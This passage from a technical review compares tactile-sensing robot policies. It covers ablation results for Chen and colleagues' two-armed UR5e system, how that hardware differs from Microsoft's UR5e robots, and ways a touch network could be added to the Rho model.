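Chen and colleagues tested the system on two UR5e arms with Sharpa hands. They recorded 100 demonstrations for each of six tasks and ran 20 trials per task, again giving credit for partial progress. The system averaged 71.5%, compared with 62.4% for T-Rex and 52.7% for FTP-1. They repeated three of the tasks with parts of the system removed.

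| Version | Twist off cap | Close zipper | Separate cups | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 67% | 60% | 90% | 72.3% |
| No forecast touch | 61% | 58% | 90% | 69.7% |
| No measured touch | 54% | 49% | 86% | 63.0% |
| No touch of either kind | 51% | 50% | 84% | 61.7% |
| Correction added to the finished chunk | 53% | 49% | 82% | 61.3% |
| No faster updates | 56% | 54% | 90% | 66.7% |

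Measured touch contributed most of the gain. Adding the forecast to measured touch gained another 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be luck with 60 trials per version. The forecast added almost nothing without measured touch. Faster updates added 5.7 points, close to the T-Rex result, and the largest difference was on the bottle cap.

Correcting a finished chunk worked no better than ignoring touch. Chen and colleagues argue that a late correction can do little to redirect a poor plan, whereas a correction during generation can still lead to a different plan.

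Much of the lead Chen and colleagues' system had over π0.5 did not come from touch. On these three tasks, π0.5 averaged 35.3%, while the system reached 61.7% without tactile input. Its base model, which predicts future video, was better at controlling these hands.

### How close the hardware is to Microsoft's

This study is the closest match of the three because Microsoft's January clips and its UR AI Trainer also use two UR5e arms, although the hands are very different.

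| | Microsoft's UR5e robots | Chen and colleagues' robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | Grippers | Five-fingered hands with 22 joints each |
| Touch sensors | Type not disclosed | Fingertip sensors that supply images |
| Cameras | Up to three views for Rho | One above the table and one on each wrist |
| Actions per second | 18 on the UR AI Trainer | 30 |
| Physical contact tasks | Plug, toolbox, small electronics | Cap, zipper, cups, dropper, whiteboard |

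A five-fingered hand can roll a tilted object back into place, but a robot with a two-finger gripper can only squeeze, loosen its grip or move its whole arm, so it has fewer ways to use the same touch reading. Some of the gains from touch may therefore be smaller on Microsoft's robots.

The lower action rate also affects reaction time. Four actions take 0.13 seconds at 30 actions a second but 0.22 seconds at 18. To react as quickly at the lower rate, a touch-equipped model on the UR AI Trainer would need an update every two or three actions.

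Chen and colleagues use plug insertion to explain why touch is useful, but their physical tests did not include it. The closest physical tasks in the three studies are FTP-1's USB plug task, where it succeeded in six of 20 trials, and T-Rex's padlock task, where it averaged a score of 47%.

### Adding touch to a model like Rho

All three designs give touch its own network and keep it out of the vision-language model. A tactile expert the size of FTP-1's would add about 6% to Rho's 5.22 billion parameters. FTP-1's expert would need changes to fit Rho, because its 18 layers connect to matching layers in π0.5's action expert, and Rho's action expert has 12 layers of a different shape. FTP-1's recordings and sensor networks would be easier to reuse.

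The results also suggest that the simplest option, putting touch readings in the unused places of Rho's state list, could make the model perform worse. Niu and colleagues added 60 force and torque values to π0.5's state input, and its average fell from 17% to 6%. When Chen and colleagues gave π0.5 the tactile images as an extra camera view, its average on the physical robot fell from 40.2% to 35.2%. Torque readings in the state list had helped π0 plug in a charger, so the method can work, but a lab should compare it with a version without touch before relying on it.

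T-Rex's training method is the most practical one to copy. It used 100 hours of touch recordings, which a lab with one robot and one type of sensor could plausibly collect. T-Rex used them in a midtraining stage like Rho's, for which Microsoft used 260 to 300 hours of data from each kind of robot. Like T-Rex, Rho goes from noise to movement in ten steps, so engineers could try the same split, with six steps that don't use touch followed by four that do. They would have to train the last four steps on touch data, including readings that are newer than the images.

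Nobody has published a test of these methods on Rho, and the two-armed results come from robots with five-fingered hands. The studies also measured how far the robot got with each task, which doesn't show how quickly it responded to a slip. A direct test would have one touch-equipped model execute 25, 10 or 4 actions between readings. Researchers could tug on the plug's cord at random moments and record how far the plug slid and how often the robot kept hold of it.
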